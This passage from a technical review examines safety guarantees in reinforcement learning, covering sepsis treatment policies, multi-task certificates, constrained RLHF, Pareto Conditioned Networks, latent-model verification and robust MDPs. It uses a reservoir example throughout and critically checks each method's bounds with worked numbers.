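Satija and colleagues then applied their methods to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data covered 20,954 intensive-care patients. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 combinations of doses.

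One objective was survival, with a reward of 100 if the patient lived and −100 otherwise. The other was avoiding rare treatments, with a penalty of 10 for any treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. The table shows the estimated survival return, where higher is better, followed by the penalty for rare treatments, where lower is better. The doctors scored 64.8 and 13.6.

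| Method | Preference for survival only | Equal weights | Preference for common treatments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.7 and 27.6 | 87.2 and 2.4 | 58.3 and 0.04 |
| S-OPT | 66.1 and 13.4 | 86.8 and 2.5 | 76.1 and 0.07 |
| H-OPT | 66.0 and 13.4 | 86.4 and 2.6 | 76.5 and 0.09 |

Under both one-sided preferences, the weighted-sum method did worse than the doctors on the neglected objective, while S-OPT and H-OPT did not. All three methods did well with equal weights, but Satija and colleagues note that weights that work this well are generally hard to find.

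The policies also differed in how aggressively they treated patients. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, often in large doses, while S-OPT with equal weights recommended them in 93.

Penalizing rare treatments through a separate objective worked better than deleting them from the data. Removing every treatment given fewer than 100 times in a state reduced the estimated survival return of ordinary learning to 11.3. The researchers' method, which used the same cut-off but penalized rare treatments separately, reached 86.8.

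No patient was treated using any of these policies, so all the survival figures are estimates from records, and there is good reason to doubt them. About 86% of the recorded patients survived. A return of 97.7 would require at least 97.7% to survive, because each survivor adds at most 100. Even S-OPT's return of 86.8 implies a survival rate of about 98%, if discounting shrinks it by the same proportion as the doctors' return. Deaths would then fall from about 14% to under 2% just from changing the doses of two standard treatments.

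Unrecorded differences between patients could produce such numbers. If doctors give high doses mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, high doses will appear harmful in the records. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because it would lack the same information. Satija and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn against taking the results to mean that the policies are ready for intensive care.

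The formal guarantee adds little here. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but for S-OPT the researchers set δ to 1 and tuned only ε, so the guaranteed probability is zero. A smaller δ would not have helped. The doctors' most common treatments appeared about 138 times per state on average, for which the formula gives a margin of error of 2.8. That margin rules out nothing, because two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure.

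Offline evaluation can still help reject policies. A method that recommends vasopressors in hundreds of states where doctors rarely use them deserves suspicion, whatever its estimated return. But showing that a new treatment policy is safe would eventually require a supervised trial, and the records can only help choose which policy to test.

### From tested valleys to new ones

Tests at one dam do not show how a policy will perform at another. Suppose a company wants to use the same policy at many dams. It tests the policy at a random sample of them, or in trusted simulations, to predict how the policy will perform at the next dam. This prediction has two sources of error, because the company sees only some of the dams and only some seasons at each.

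Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each of n sampled tasks. Each bound is wrong with probability at most β. They then count how many bounds fall below a required level and use this count to derive a number ε such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches the required level in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all tasks.

If every one of the n bounds had to be correct at once, β would have to be extremely small. The theorem instead allows some of them to be wrong. It requires at least K of the bounds that meet the required level to be correct, and if all n of them meet it, ε solves

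P(at least K of n bounds are correct) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(at most n − K failures in n tasks)

where each bound is correct with probability 1 − β and each task is a failure with probability ε. Dividing δ by n + 1 makes the result valid for every K, so the user can try them all and keep the best.

The experiments used β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. At these settings, if every sampled task meets the requirement, the formula certifies about 80% of all tasks from a sample of 50, 88% from 100 and 93% from 200. Because β is so small, a valley must go 180 test seasons without a flood to count as meeting a requirement of floods in at most 5% of seasons.

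Schnitzer and colleagues tested simulated walking robots with varying mass and size, and a navigating robot that received new instructions each time. Their samples ranged from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. Compared with estimates from 10 million runs per environment, the certificates never overstated safety and were closest where safety was high. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, which is a large advantage over SPIBB's bounds. However, the method needs runs of the new policy, whereas SPIBB learns from old records.

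The certificate covers average performance within a task, so a season can still go badly in a valley where average performance is good. To bound the risk of the next single run in a new valley, the company can use only one run from each sampled valley, because runs in the same valley share its peculiarities. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, one season without failure in each of 59 valleys certifies a failure probability below 5%, while a thousand such seasons in one valley would not.

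Tasks can also differ in their rewards, so the sampled "tasks" could be preferences. A 93% certificate would then mean that the policy performs well for at least 93% of randomly drawn preferences. It would not cover every preference, and a council does not choose its preference at random. The theorem also requires future tasks to come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

### A harm limit for language models

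Developers of language models face a similar conflict between objectives, because a model that helps with every request will also help with dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit.

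Lagrangian methods train a model towards a limit on expected cost, but they do not certify that the final model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a Seldonian test to this kind of training. The algorithm trains the language model against a cautious version of the limit, then uses separate data to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost. It accepts the model only if this bound is within the original limit.

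The test certifies an average score from the learned cost model. Suppose harmless answers score −1 and harmful ones score 15. If 5% of answers are harmful, the average is −0.2, which meets a limit of zero. Scoring harmful answers 1 and all others 0 would prevent harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, and the average would then be the probability of a harmful answer.

The certificate would still depend on how well the cost model detects harm. If the model flags none of 600 test answers, the share of answers it would flag is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But the true share of harmful answers could be almost 1% if the model detects only half of them, and almost 5% if it detects only a tenth. A detection rate measured before training is unreliable afterwards, because training rewards answers with low predicted cost, including harmful ones that the cost model misses.

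More test prompts do not reduce this error, since they only give a more precise estimate of how often the cost model labels answers harmful. People could instead judge the final model's answers. If they found no harm in 600 randomly chosen answers, the 0.5% bound would apply to harm as they judge it. Human judgement is slower and more expensive, but a developer needs it only for the final test. The cost model can still score the far larger number of answers produced in training.

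## Can one neural network holding many trade-offs be verified?

Certifying 10,000 policies took 2.38 million test runs in the earlier calculation, and a single neural network can hold far more than 10,000. If the network takes the desired trade-off as an input, each value of that input produces a different policy. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have tried to learn a small model of the environment, bound its error and then calculate what each policy will do.

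### One network, many policies

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train a network that takes three inputs: the current state, a desired return for each objective, and a horizon (the number of steps left to collect that return). For each action, the network outputs a score for how likely the action is to lead to the desired return in time.

The Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) learns by classification, with actions as the labels. Suppose a reservoir agent produces 4, 3 and 3 units of power over three weeks. This run provides three training examples, one per week. Each input combines that week's state with the number of weeks left and a target for the remaining power, and the correct label is the action the agent took. The target is 10 units with three weeks left, 6 with two weeks left and 3 with one week left. Even a run with a bad return provides usable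 labels, because it shows which actions lead to that return.

To find better policies, the agent picks a return that no other recorded return dominates and raises one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation. It then runs the network with this higher target. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target and shortens the horizon by one. The agent adds the new run to its training data, and keeps the data at a fixed size by dropping runs that are far from the front or too similar to others.

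Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with an evolutionary method and a method that trains a separate policy for each weighting of the objectives. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten points on the Pareto front, only PCN found all ten. PCN also did well with up to nine objectives. With four or fewer objectives, however, the evolutionary method's largest gap from any point on the front was often as small as PCN's or smaller.

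After training, PCN always takes the action with the highest score, so each target gives a deterministic policy. An operator who wants the mixture of A and B can still toss a coin between two targets at the start of a season.

### When a lucky run becomes a target

PCN evaluates a target using single runs, but a policy's value is an average over runs. This difference matters when chance affects the outcome. The table shows what PCN would record in the reservoir example if each setting always produced its expected power.

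| Setting | Return of a dry season (power, floods) | Average return | Probability of a dry season |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, −0.10) | 0.90 |
| B | (6, 0) | (6, −0.02) | 0.98 |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| D | (3.5, 0) | (3.5, −0.01) | 0.99 |
| E | (5, 0) | (5, −0.05) | 0.95 |

A single dry season with A returns 10 units and no flood, which dominates every other return in the second column. PCN's front then contains only that return, which looks perfect. An operator who requests it gets A, which floods the valley in one season out of ten.

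This can easily happen, since nine out of ten seasons with A are dry. More training does not help, because the dry season stays in the data as the best recorded return. The network can still imitate C if the operator asks for 2 units, but an operator choosing from the front has no reason to do so.

In the WAE-PCN paper, Delgrange and colleagues point out this weakness. They propose calculating each policy's average return in a learned model and dropping the targets that the policy misses on average. The model comes from earlier work on verifying single policies.

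### A model small enough to check

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) starts from a policy that an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm has already trained for one reward. Its method, WAE-MDP, uses runs of this policy to learn a latent model, a small model that stands in for a large or unknown environment. The latent model has four parts.

1. An encoder turns each state into a short string of bits, called its latent state. With 9 bits there are 512 latent states, however detailed the original states are.
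2. A transition function gives the probability of moving from one latent state to another after each action.
3. A reward function gives the reward for each action in each latent state.
4. A distilled policy imitates the original one but chooses its actions from the latent state alone.

Some of the bits are labels that the designer defines, such as "the water is above the safe level". The encoder copies these labels exactly, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state. This works only if the designer can recognise an unsafe state from the sensor readings.

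The transition function has to predict the bits jointly. Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise. A model that predicted the "goal" and "unsafe" bits independently would put a quarter of the probability on states that are both. WAE-MDP avoids this by making the prediction of each bit depend on the bits before it.

Because the latent model has finitely many states, standard model-checking algorithms can compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state in it. The result applies to the distilled policy, so the operator has to use that policy.

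### How close is the model to the environment?

Two states are bisimilar if an observer could never tell them apart by their behaviour. They must have the same labels and give the same reward for each action, and each action must lead to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. The definition extends to whole models, so a state in the environment can be bisimilar to its latent state.

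Exact bisimilarity is too strict for a learned model. If the river floods with probability 0.02 and the model's estimate is 0.0201, the river and the model are not bisimilar. Delgrange and colleagues therefore define the distance between two states as the largest difference between them over a family of properties, including the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This distance is zero only for bisimilar states.

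Nobody can compute this distance directly in an unknown environment, but two simpler quantities bound it. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the actual reward and the model's reward. The transition loss L_T is the average distance between the actual and modelled probability distributions over the next latent state. If any two different latent states count as one unit apart, the distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. For example, a model that gives a flood probability of 0.03 instead of 0.02 misplaces 0.01.

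For the discounted probability of reaching some set of states, the average error of the latent model is at most

γL_T / (1 − γ)

The denominator appears because the model can be wrong at every step. An error of L_T at each future step adds up to L_T(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals γL_T/(1 − γ).

### What the failure checks established

The experiments covered five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The distilled policies recovered the performance of the originals, and training them was up to ten times faster than with an earlier method based on a different type of autoencoder. Policies that react strongly to small amounts of noise, such as those in some robot simulations, were hard to distil.

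Delgrange and colleagues then computed the discounted probability that the agent fails before an episode ends. The table gives their results at γ = 0.99. The last column gives the value of the bound above, calculated from the measured transition losses.

| Task | Latent states | Computed failure probability | Transition loss | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
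| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 13 or more rules out nothing. Keeping the error within 0.01 would require a transition loss of about 0.0001, roughly 1,300 times smaller than the lowest loss in the table. The computed probabilities may still be good estimates, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are.

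Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look small. In Acrobot, the agent fails if it doesn't swing a two-part arm up to a target height before the episode ends. If the episode ends after 500 steps, each failure counts for only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The computed value of 0.002 would then mean that about 30% of episodes fail.

### Folding every target into one policy

WAE-MDP needs runs of a single policy, but PCN has a different policy for each target. Delgrange and colleagues combine the two by adding the target and the horizon to the state. For example, the state "a half-full lake" becomes "a half-full lake, with 6 units of power still to produce, no floods allowed and two weeks left". At the end of each episode, the process resets and draws a new target. In this "target-augmented process", the entire network is one policy, so a single latent model can describe it.

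Their main theorem applies the earlier bound to each objective and adds up the results. Averaged over the states the policy visits, the total difference between the N values in the environment and those in the latent model is at most

(L_R + γ N K_V L_T) / (1 − γ)

where K_V is the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ, and L_R now adds up the reward errors of all the objectives. The probability bound stays the same as before.

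A hypothetical case has two objectives, rewards of at most 1, a reward loss of 0.01 and a transition loss of 0.001. This transition loss is far lower than any in the table of control tasks.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible return on one objective | 10 | 100 |
| Bound on the total error in the two values | 0.28 | 20.8 |
| Bound on the error in a probability | 0.009 | 0.099 |

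Making the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), ten times longer makes the bound on values about 74 times larger, because most of the bound grows with the square of the horizon. An error of 0.28 may be acceptable for power, but the theorem does not rule out the whole error falling on the flood objective, where 0.28 expected floods is 14 times the limit of 0.02.

The probability bound is more useful for safety. At γ = 0.9, a computed flood probability of 0.011 stays within the flood limit even if an error of 0.009 is added. At γ = 0.99, the error could be five times the limit, so no computed probability would be low enough to guarantee that the limit is met.

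### The probability of reaching a target

The latent model can also give the probability that a run reaches its target. One bit of the latent state records whether the horizon has run out with nothing left to collect, and model checking computes the probability that the agent reaches a state where that bit is set. In the reservoir example, an exact model would give the last column of the earlier table, so the operator would see that A delivers its 10 units and keeps the valley dry only 90% of the time, compared with 98% for B's 6 units.

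This number measures something different from the average. Setting A has an average return of (10, −0.10), but the probability of reaching exactly that return is zero because no single season can contain a tenth of a flood. Requiring an exact match is also a problem when rewards vary continuously. A dry season that produces 10.1 units misses a target of 10, although the operator would be pleased with it. A practical version would have to count every return that is close enough to the target or better.

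The theorem covers the discounted probability. A run can reach its target only when the horizon ends, so dividing by γ raised to the length of the horizon gives the ordinary probability. With ten steps and γ = 0.9, the divisor is about 0.35, so an error of 0.009 in the discounted probability becomes an error of about 0.026 in the ordinary probability, which exceeds the flood limit.

### WAE-PCN in the whirlpool test

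WAE-PCN trains the network and the latent model together, so that the model can remove misleading targets during the search. The two learn from separate sets of runs. PCN learns from the best runs so far, but a model trained on those would be badly biased. For example, if the data contained only the dry seasons of A, the model would learn that A never floods. The latent model therefore learns from fresh runs in which the current policy pursues each target on the front, including the runs that go badly.

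Training repeats the following steps.

1. Update the latent model from the fresh runs and the network from the best runs, keeping the encoder fixed while the network changes.
2. For each of the best runs, use the latent model to compute the average return the policy would get with that run's target. Keep the runs whose targets have the best averages.
3. Explore with more ambitious targets, and add the results to the best runs.
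4. Run the current policy on every target on the front to collect new data for the latent model.

Delgrange and colleagues tested WAE-PCN on a small version of Deep Sea Treasure with a whirlpool. The submarine can collect treasures worth 1, 2 or 3, using 1, 3 or 5 units of fuel, respectively. Entering the whirlpool also uses 5 units and leads to a treasure worth 5 with probability 0.1; otherwise, the submarine is damaged and collects nothing. The whirlpool therefore yields an average treasure of only 0.5, but an occasional return of 5 leads PCN to drop the reliable treasure worth 3.

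None of the 18 training runs of WAE-PCN made this mistake. Two kept the whirlpool as an additional target, but also kept the treasure worth 3. However, only 8 of the 18 runs ended with the full front. In the latent model, the treasure worth 3 had a value between 2 and 2.5, so it seemed barely better than the treasure worth 2 and seemed to require much more fuel. Five of the learned policies wandered indefinitely without reaching any treasure.

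Almost every run had the full front at some point and then lost it. According to Delgrange and colleagues, 17 of the 18 would have succeeded without this instability. They suspect a feedback loop in which a change to the encoder changes the policy, which in turn changes the data, the model's estimates and the targets that survive. They call the work preliminary and say the next step is to stabilise the training.

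The test supports judging targets by their averages but does not test the guarantee. The paper reports no values for L_R or L_T in this task, so readers cannot compare the theorem's bound with the actual errors. The agent also did not use the probability of reaching a target to select policies. Delgrange and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Does the guarantee cover unexpected events?

The abstract of the WAE-PCN paper promises guarantees "especially towards unexpected events". The unexpected events in the paper are random outcomes such as the whirlpool, the mildest of the three kinds described earlier. Calculating averages helps with these outcomes, but the theorem is weakest for rare events, because both losses are averages over the states the policy usually visits.

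At γ = 0.9 and a transition loss of 0.001, the average error in a probability is at most 0.009. A model that is exactly right 99.1% of the time and completely wrong otherwise would satisfy this bound. If the lake is nearly full 0.9% of the time, the bound alone does not rule out a model that assigns zero probability to a flood in those states, even if a flood is certain in them.

Rare states also have little influence on the measured loss. If the policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps and the model gets every transition from it wrong, the loss rises by only 0.0001. A sample of 15,000 independent transitions has a 22% chance of not including that state at all.

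A second result in the paper concerns individual states. If two states have the same latent state, their probabilities of reaching a goal differ by at most

γL_T / (1 − γ) × (1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are how often the policy visits them. For two states that each have a frequency of 0.0001, with γ = 0.99 and a transition loss of 0.001, this gives 0.099 × 20,000 = 1,980. Since the difference can never exceed 1, the bound says nothing. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a transition loss of about 5 in a billion. If the water level is continuous, the probability of any exact level is zero and the formula gives no finite bound at all.

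Combining many policies into one creates a similar problem for rare targets. If the process draws 100 targets equally often, with episodes of equal length, an average error of 0.009 could mean an error of 0.9 for one target and none for the other 99. An operator who has chosen a target can deal with this by measuring the losses again, using only runs with that target. The proof then covers the policy the operator will use, but the operator has to repeat the measurement for every policy that matters.

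The other two kinds of unexpected event cause more trouble. If the climate becomes wetter, the theorem still holds, but the losses measured on the old river are no longer the right inputs. If a landslide falls into the lake, the encoder still has to assign some latent state to the strange sensor readings. The policy then acts as if the lake were in a familiar condition, and the latent model gives a prediction with no warning that the readings are unusual.

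### A guarantee from the first step

An operator usually wants to know how likely a flood is from the start of the season, not from an average state. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) proves an error bound, measured from the start of an episode, for the probability of reaching a goal safely before the episode ends. The error is at most the transition loss times the average episode length, divided by 1 − γ. With a loss of 0.001 and an average of ten steps per episode, the bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

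Adding up the errors along an episode gives a better bound. At each step, the model assigns some probability to the wrong next states, which changes the final probability by at most that amount. The total error is therefore at most the transition loss times the average episode length, with no division by 1 − γ. In the example, this bound is 0.01, even without discounting. A sufficiently accurate latent model could provide a useful certificate for short episodes.

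Showing that the model is accurate enough is harder. For each observed transition, the published method records the probability the latent model gave it, then subtracts the average from 1. The result, plus a margin for sampling error, is an upper bound on the transition loss. About 15,000 independent transitions are enough to keep this margin at 0.01 with 95% confidence.

But the estimate counts ordinary chance as model error. Suppose the model has B's flood probability exactly right. It gives a probability of 0.98 to the dry seasons, which make up 98% of the data, and 0.02 to the rest. The average probability is 0.9608, so the estimated loss is 0.039 although the true loss is zero. The estimated loss is almost twice the flood limit, and neither more data nor better training can reduce it.

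Counting floods in test runs is therefore the better way to estimate a single flood probability. A latent model is more attractive when the operator wants to check many properties of the same policy, because one bound on the losses covers all of them.

### Joining verified policies

Latent models can also be combined to solve a larger task. Delgrange and colleagues consider a building in which an agent must reach a distant room while avoiding moving adversaries. They train a separate policy for leaving a room through each exit, along with a latent model of the room. A planning algorithm then chooses which exit to take in each room.

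The planner treats each room as a single step and multiplies the success probabilities along the route. If the agent crosses each of three rooms safely with probability 0.9, it crosses all three with probability 0.729. The planner must also track which door the agent came through, since an exit that is safe to reach from one door may be dangerous to reach from another.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent enters each room under the conditions in which it trained. In practice, these conditions depend on what happened in the previous rooms. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the training losses can still bound the error of the whole system if the agent trained from all the states in which it may enter a room. Their bound includes a correction factor for the difference between training and use. This factor is the largest ratio between any state's entry probabilities in training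 and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 100 states, the factor is about 14,000.

The experiments used rooms of 20 by 20 squares. An ordinary deep learning agent trained on a map of nine rooms failed to learn a route to the goal. The combined system needed only four trained policies, one for each direction, and could reuse them on larger maps. The table shows how often the combined system reached the goal and compares the latent model's discounted success probability with the measured one.

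| Map of rooms | Lives | Reached the goal | Predicted, discounted | Measured, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In four of the five rows, the prediction is more than 20 times too high, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the predictions as close to the measurements. The estimated transition losses for the four policies were between 0.48 and 0.78. Some of this loss may come from the adversaries' random movement rather than errors in the model, but the resulting bounds are far above 1 either way. The results show that combining policies can solve tasks that a single policy cannot, but they do not certify how often the combination succeeds.

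An engineer could avoid the correction factor by running the complete system and measuring its transition loss directly. But this gives up the main advantage of composition, that each part needs to be verified only once. A policy for one dam would need a new measurement whenever an upstream operator changed how water arrives.

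## Do guarantees survive changes within known bounds?

A certificate for a dam policy usually relies on flood probabilities from ordinary years. In such years, the mixture of A and B that produces 7.5 units of power has a flood probability of 0.05, which is exactly the limit. If a stormy season doubles the flood probability of every setting, A floods the valley with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.04. The mixture's flood probability is then 0.375 × 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.10, twice the limit, even though the original proof contains no mistake.

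An operator can plan for such storms by choosing a policy that stays within 0.025 in an ordinary season, so that it still stays within 0.05 when every flood probability doubles. The most productive such policy runs A in 6.25% of seasons and B in the rest. It produces an average of 0.0625 × 10 + 0.9375 × 6 = 6.25 units per season. The loss of 1.25 units, called the "price of robustness", occurs whether or not storms come.

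### What the price depends on

More severe storms require a greater sacrifice in performance. The table shows the best policy under a limit of 0.05 when a storm multiplies every flood probability by a given factor.

| Factor | Best policy | Power | Flood probability in an ordinary season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no storm) | 37.5% A, 62.5% B | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 16.7% A, 83.3% B | 6.67 | 0.033 |
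| 2 | 6.25% A, 93.75% B | 6.25 | 0.025 |
| 2.5 | B | 6 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 50% B, 50% C | 4 | 0.01 |

If the limit applied to the average over all seasons, and one season in ten were stormy, the operator could run A in about 32% of seasons and produce 7.27 units. That gives up much less production than planning for the worst case, but the flood probability in a stormy season would be 0.09.

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) describes another alternative, a chance-constrained approach proposed by critics who find worst-case models too restrictive. This approach treats the model's probabilities as random and requires the limit to hold with a chosen probability. If that probability is 95%, an operator who puts the chance of a stormy climate at 4% can ignore storms, but one who puts it at 6% has to accept the full loss of 1.25 units. The decision then depends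 on a probability that few people could estimate so precisely.

### When nature picks the probabilities

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set U, and the agent solves

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of V(π, P)

where V(π, P) is the value of policy π under transition probabilities P. Researchers often describe this as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the worst probabilities in the set. In an interval MDP, the set consists of a range for each transition probability, such as 0.02 to 0.04 for a flood under B. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states the resulting guarantee: *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) notes that the optimal robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value in every model the set allows.

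The usual algorithm works backwards, as ordinary value iteration does, with an extra minimum for nature:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here P ranges over the distributions that the set allows for action a in state s. With intervals, finding the minimum takes only a few additions. Suppose an action can lead to a normal lake (worth 10, probability 0.80–0.95), a high lake (worth 6, probability 0.04–0.15) or a flood (worth −100, probability 0.01–0.05). The calculation first gives each outcome its minimum probability, which uses up 0.85. The remaining 0.15 goes to the worst outcomes first, so the flood gets another 0.04 and the high lake another 0.11. The worst-case probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which give an average value of 3.9.

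This calculation assumes that nature chooses separately for each action in each state, a property called sa-rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also covers s-rectangularity, which lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. Either assumption makes it possible to adapt the standard algorithms. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume sa-rectangularity to keep the problem tractable.

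In the standard model, the probabilities can also change at every step, as *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) points out. The guarantee therefore covers a river whose flood probabilities change from season to season, as long as they stay within the set.

### When separate choices are too pessimistic

In a hypothetical valley, storms come in either spring or autumn, but never both in the same year. Under the operator's policy, the stormy season has a flood probability of 0.04 and the other season 0.01. The probability of a flood during the year is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or just under 0.05, whichever season is stormy. A rectangular model also allows storms in both seasons, which raises the worst-case probability to 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. An operator using this model with a yearly limit of 0.05 would reject the policy, even though it meets the limit in every year that can occur.

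One remedy is to let a few shared factors determine many transition probabilities at once. A single variable for the timing of the storms would rule out the impossible year. Grand-Clément's notes also cover "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" sets, which limit how many probabilities can deviate from their normal values. If B runs for ten seasons and at most one of them is stormy, the worst-case probability of at least one flood is about 0.20, compared with 0.34 in a rectangular model, where all ten can be stormy. But with such sets, nature's choices depend on one another, so the step-by-step calculation no longer works in general.

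If only a few versions of the river are plausible, the operator can list them. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies such lists for agents that cannot observe the full state. Its example is the conservation of an endangered bird species, where experts propose different models and nobody has a reason to prefer any one model. The aim is to find a single policy that does as well as possible in the worst of the listed environments.

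The environment is set at the start and cannot change afterwards. If the two possible environments are spring storms and autumn storms, the policy above meets the yearly limit. A rectangular method could combine different experts' worst predictions into a model of the river that none of them believes is correct.

To compute a policy, Bovy and colleagues make one copy of every state for each environment. Each copy records the condition of the river and which expert is right, but the agent cannot observe the latter. Nature chooses only the probabilities of the starting copies. An algorithm that combines linear programming with a standard method for partially observable problems can then approximate the best policy.

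Since the environment stays fixed, the agent can also learn about it along the way. But learning from floods is slow, and each flood does damage. Even if B's flood probability is 0.04 per season, the probability of two or more floods in ten seasons is only 0.058, so a rain gauge would help more. Bovy and colleagues also warn that all the experts must measure rewards on the same scale. If one expert counts a flood as −1,000 and another counts the same damage as −100, the worst case mostly reflects the first expert's choice of units.

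Council members may agree about the river but disagree about how much floods matter. If they want weights on flood probability between 40 and 100, each setting can be judged by its lowest score over that range. A scores between 0 and 6, while B scores between 4 and 5.2. B has the best worst case of the five settings, even though A would be best at a weight of 40. Grand-Clément studies this connection between robust and multi-objective problems under the name worst-case scalarization.

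### One policy for every target

*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) combines interval models with several objectives. A user sets a target for each objective, and a single policy must meet all the targets for any transition probabilities within the intervals.

The paper's smallest example has two actions. One earns 3 points and reaches a target state with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The other earns 1 point and reaches it with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. A guarantee has to use the lower ends of these ranges, even though the first action is better in both respects at the upper ends. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss guarantees a probability of 11/30, or about 0.37, of reaching the target and earns 2 points on average. No policy can guarantee a probability above 2/5.

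Hahn and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof uses intervals of zero width, so the problem is this hard even when all the probabilities are known. The difficulty comes from having many targets, because a policy may need to remember which ones it has reached. Ten targets give 1,024 combinations of reached and unreached targets, and the algorithm may need a copy of every state for each combination.

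The algorithm extends the procedure of Forejt and colleagues, which tries different weights on the objectives until it can show that a request is achievable or impossible. In each round, the extended version uses value iteration to find the policy with the best worst-case weighted sum. Each round still takes polynomial time. The policies it finds also approximate the robust Pareto front.

In one case study, Hahn and colleagues considered a robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or travelling too far. They divided the map into 204 cells and gave the robot four actions in each. The intervals reflected uncertainty about the robot's exact position within a cell. They computed policies for three requests.

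| Minimum probability of success | Maximum average distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | Takes a long route through open space |
| 0.90 | 45 | Chooses at random between safe and risky routes |
| 0.66 | 25 | Tries a narrow passage |

In 500 simulated runs of each policy, the results were consistent with the requested limits.

In the other case study, a visitor had to cross a museum of 14 by 14 cells within 40 steps, while keeping the average penalty for entering closed exhibitions at or below 70. The intervals represented uncertainty about how strongly popular exhibits would attract the visitor. Under one computed policy, the visitor mostly ignored the first closed exhibitions, which carried a penalty of only 2, but avoided later ones with penalties of up to 64. All the experiments took a few seconds on a laptop.

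### Each objective can have its own worst case

The algorithm treats the worst case of a weighted sum as the weighted sum of the separate worst cases, a flaw that matters for safety. The two are equal only if the same case is worst for every objective. This holds for the storm, which raises flood risk and leaves power unchanged, but rainfall can affect both.

The table shows a hypothetical policy in a dry and a wet year. The last two columns give its power minus w times its flood probability.

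| Year | Power | Flood probability | Score at w = 40 | Score at w = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | 0.02 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Wet | 7 | 0.04 | 5.4 | 1 |

This policy guarantees at least 5 units of power and a flood probability of at most 0.04. At a weight of 40, however, the dry year has the worse weighted sum, so the published value iteration would record a flood probability of 0.02. An operator with a limit of 0.02 would then accept a policy that exceeds this limit in wet years. At a weight of 150, the algorithm would record 7 units of power, which the policy does not produce in dry years.

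The robot's objectives can conflict in the same way. A collision ends the trip, so an early crash keeps the distance short but greatly reduces the probability of success. The simulations could not reliably reveal this problem because they tested the robot's simulated movements rather than the worst probabilities in the intervals.

A designer can correct the algorithm's positive answers by re-evaluating each policy separately for each objective, assuming the worst case for that objective alone. The corrected guarantees then carry over to mixtures of the policies. If the corrected values meet the request, the operator can rely on them. Otherwise, a policy that the weighted sums did not select may still meet the request.

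Evaluating each setting at its own worst case can also change which settings are on the Pareto front. In the original reservoir table, B dominates E. But suppose B's flood probability could rise to 0.12 and E's only to 0.06. E would then have the lower worst-case flood probability and join the robust front, so an operator should consider the uncertainty before deleting a dominated setting.

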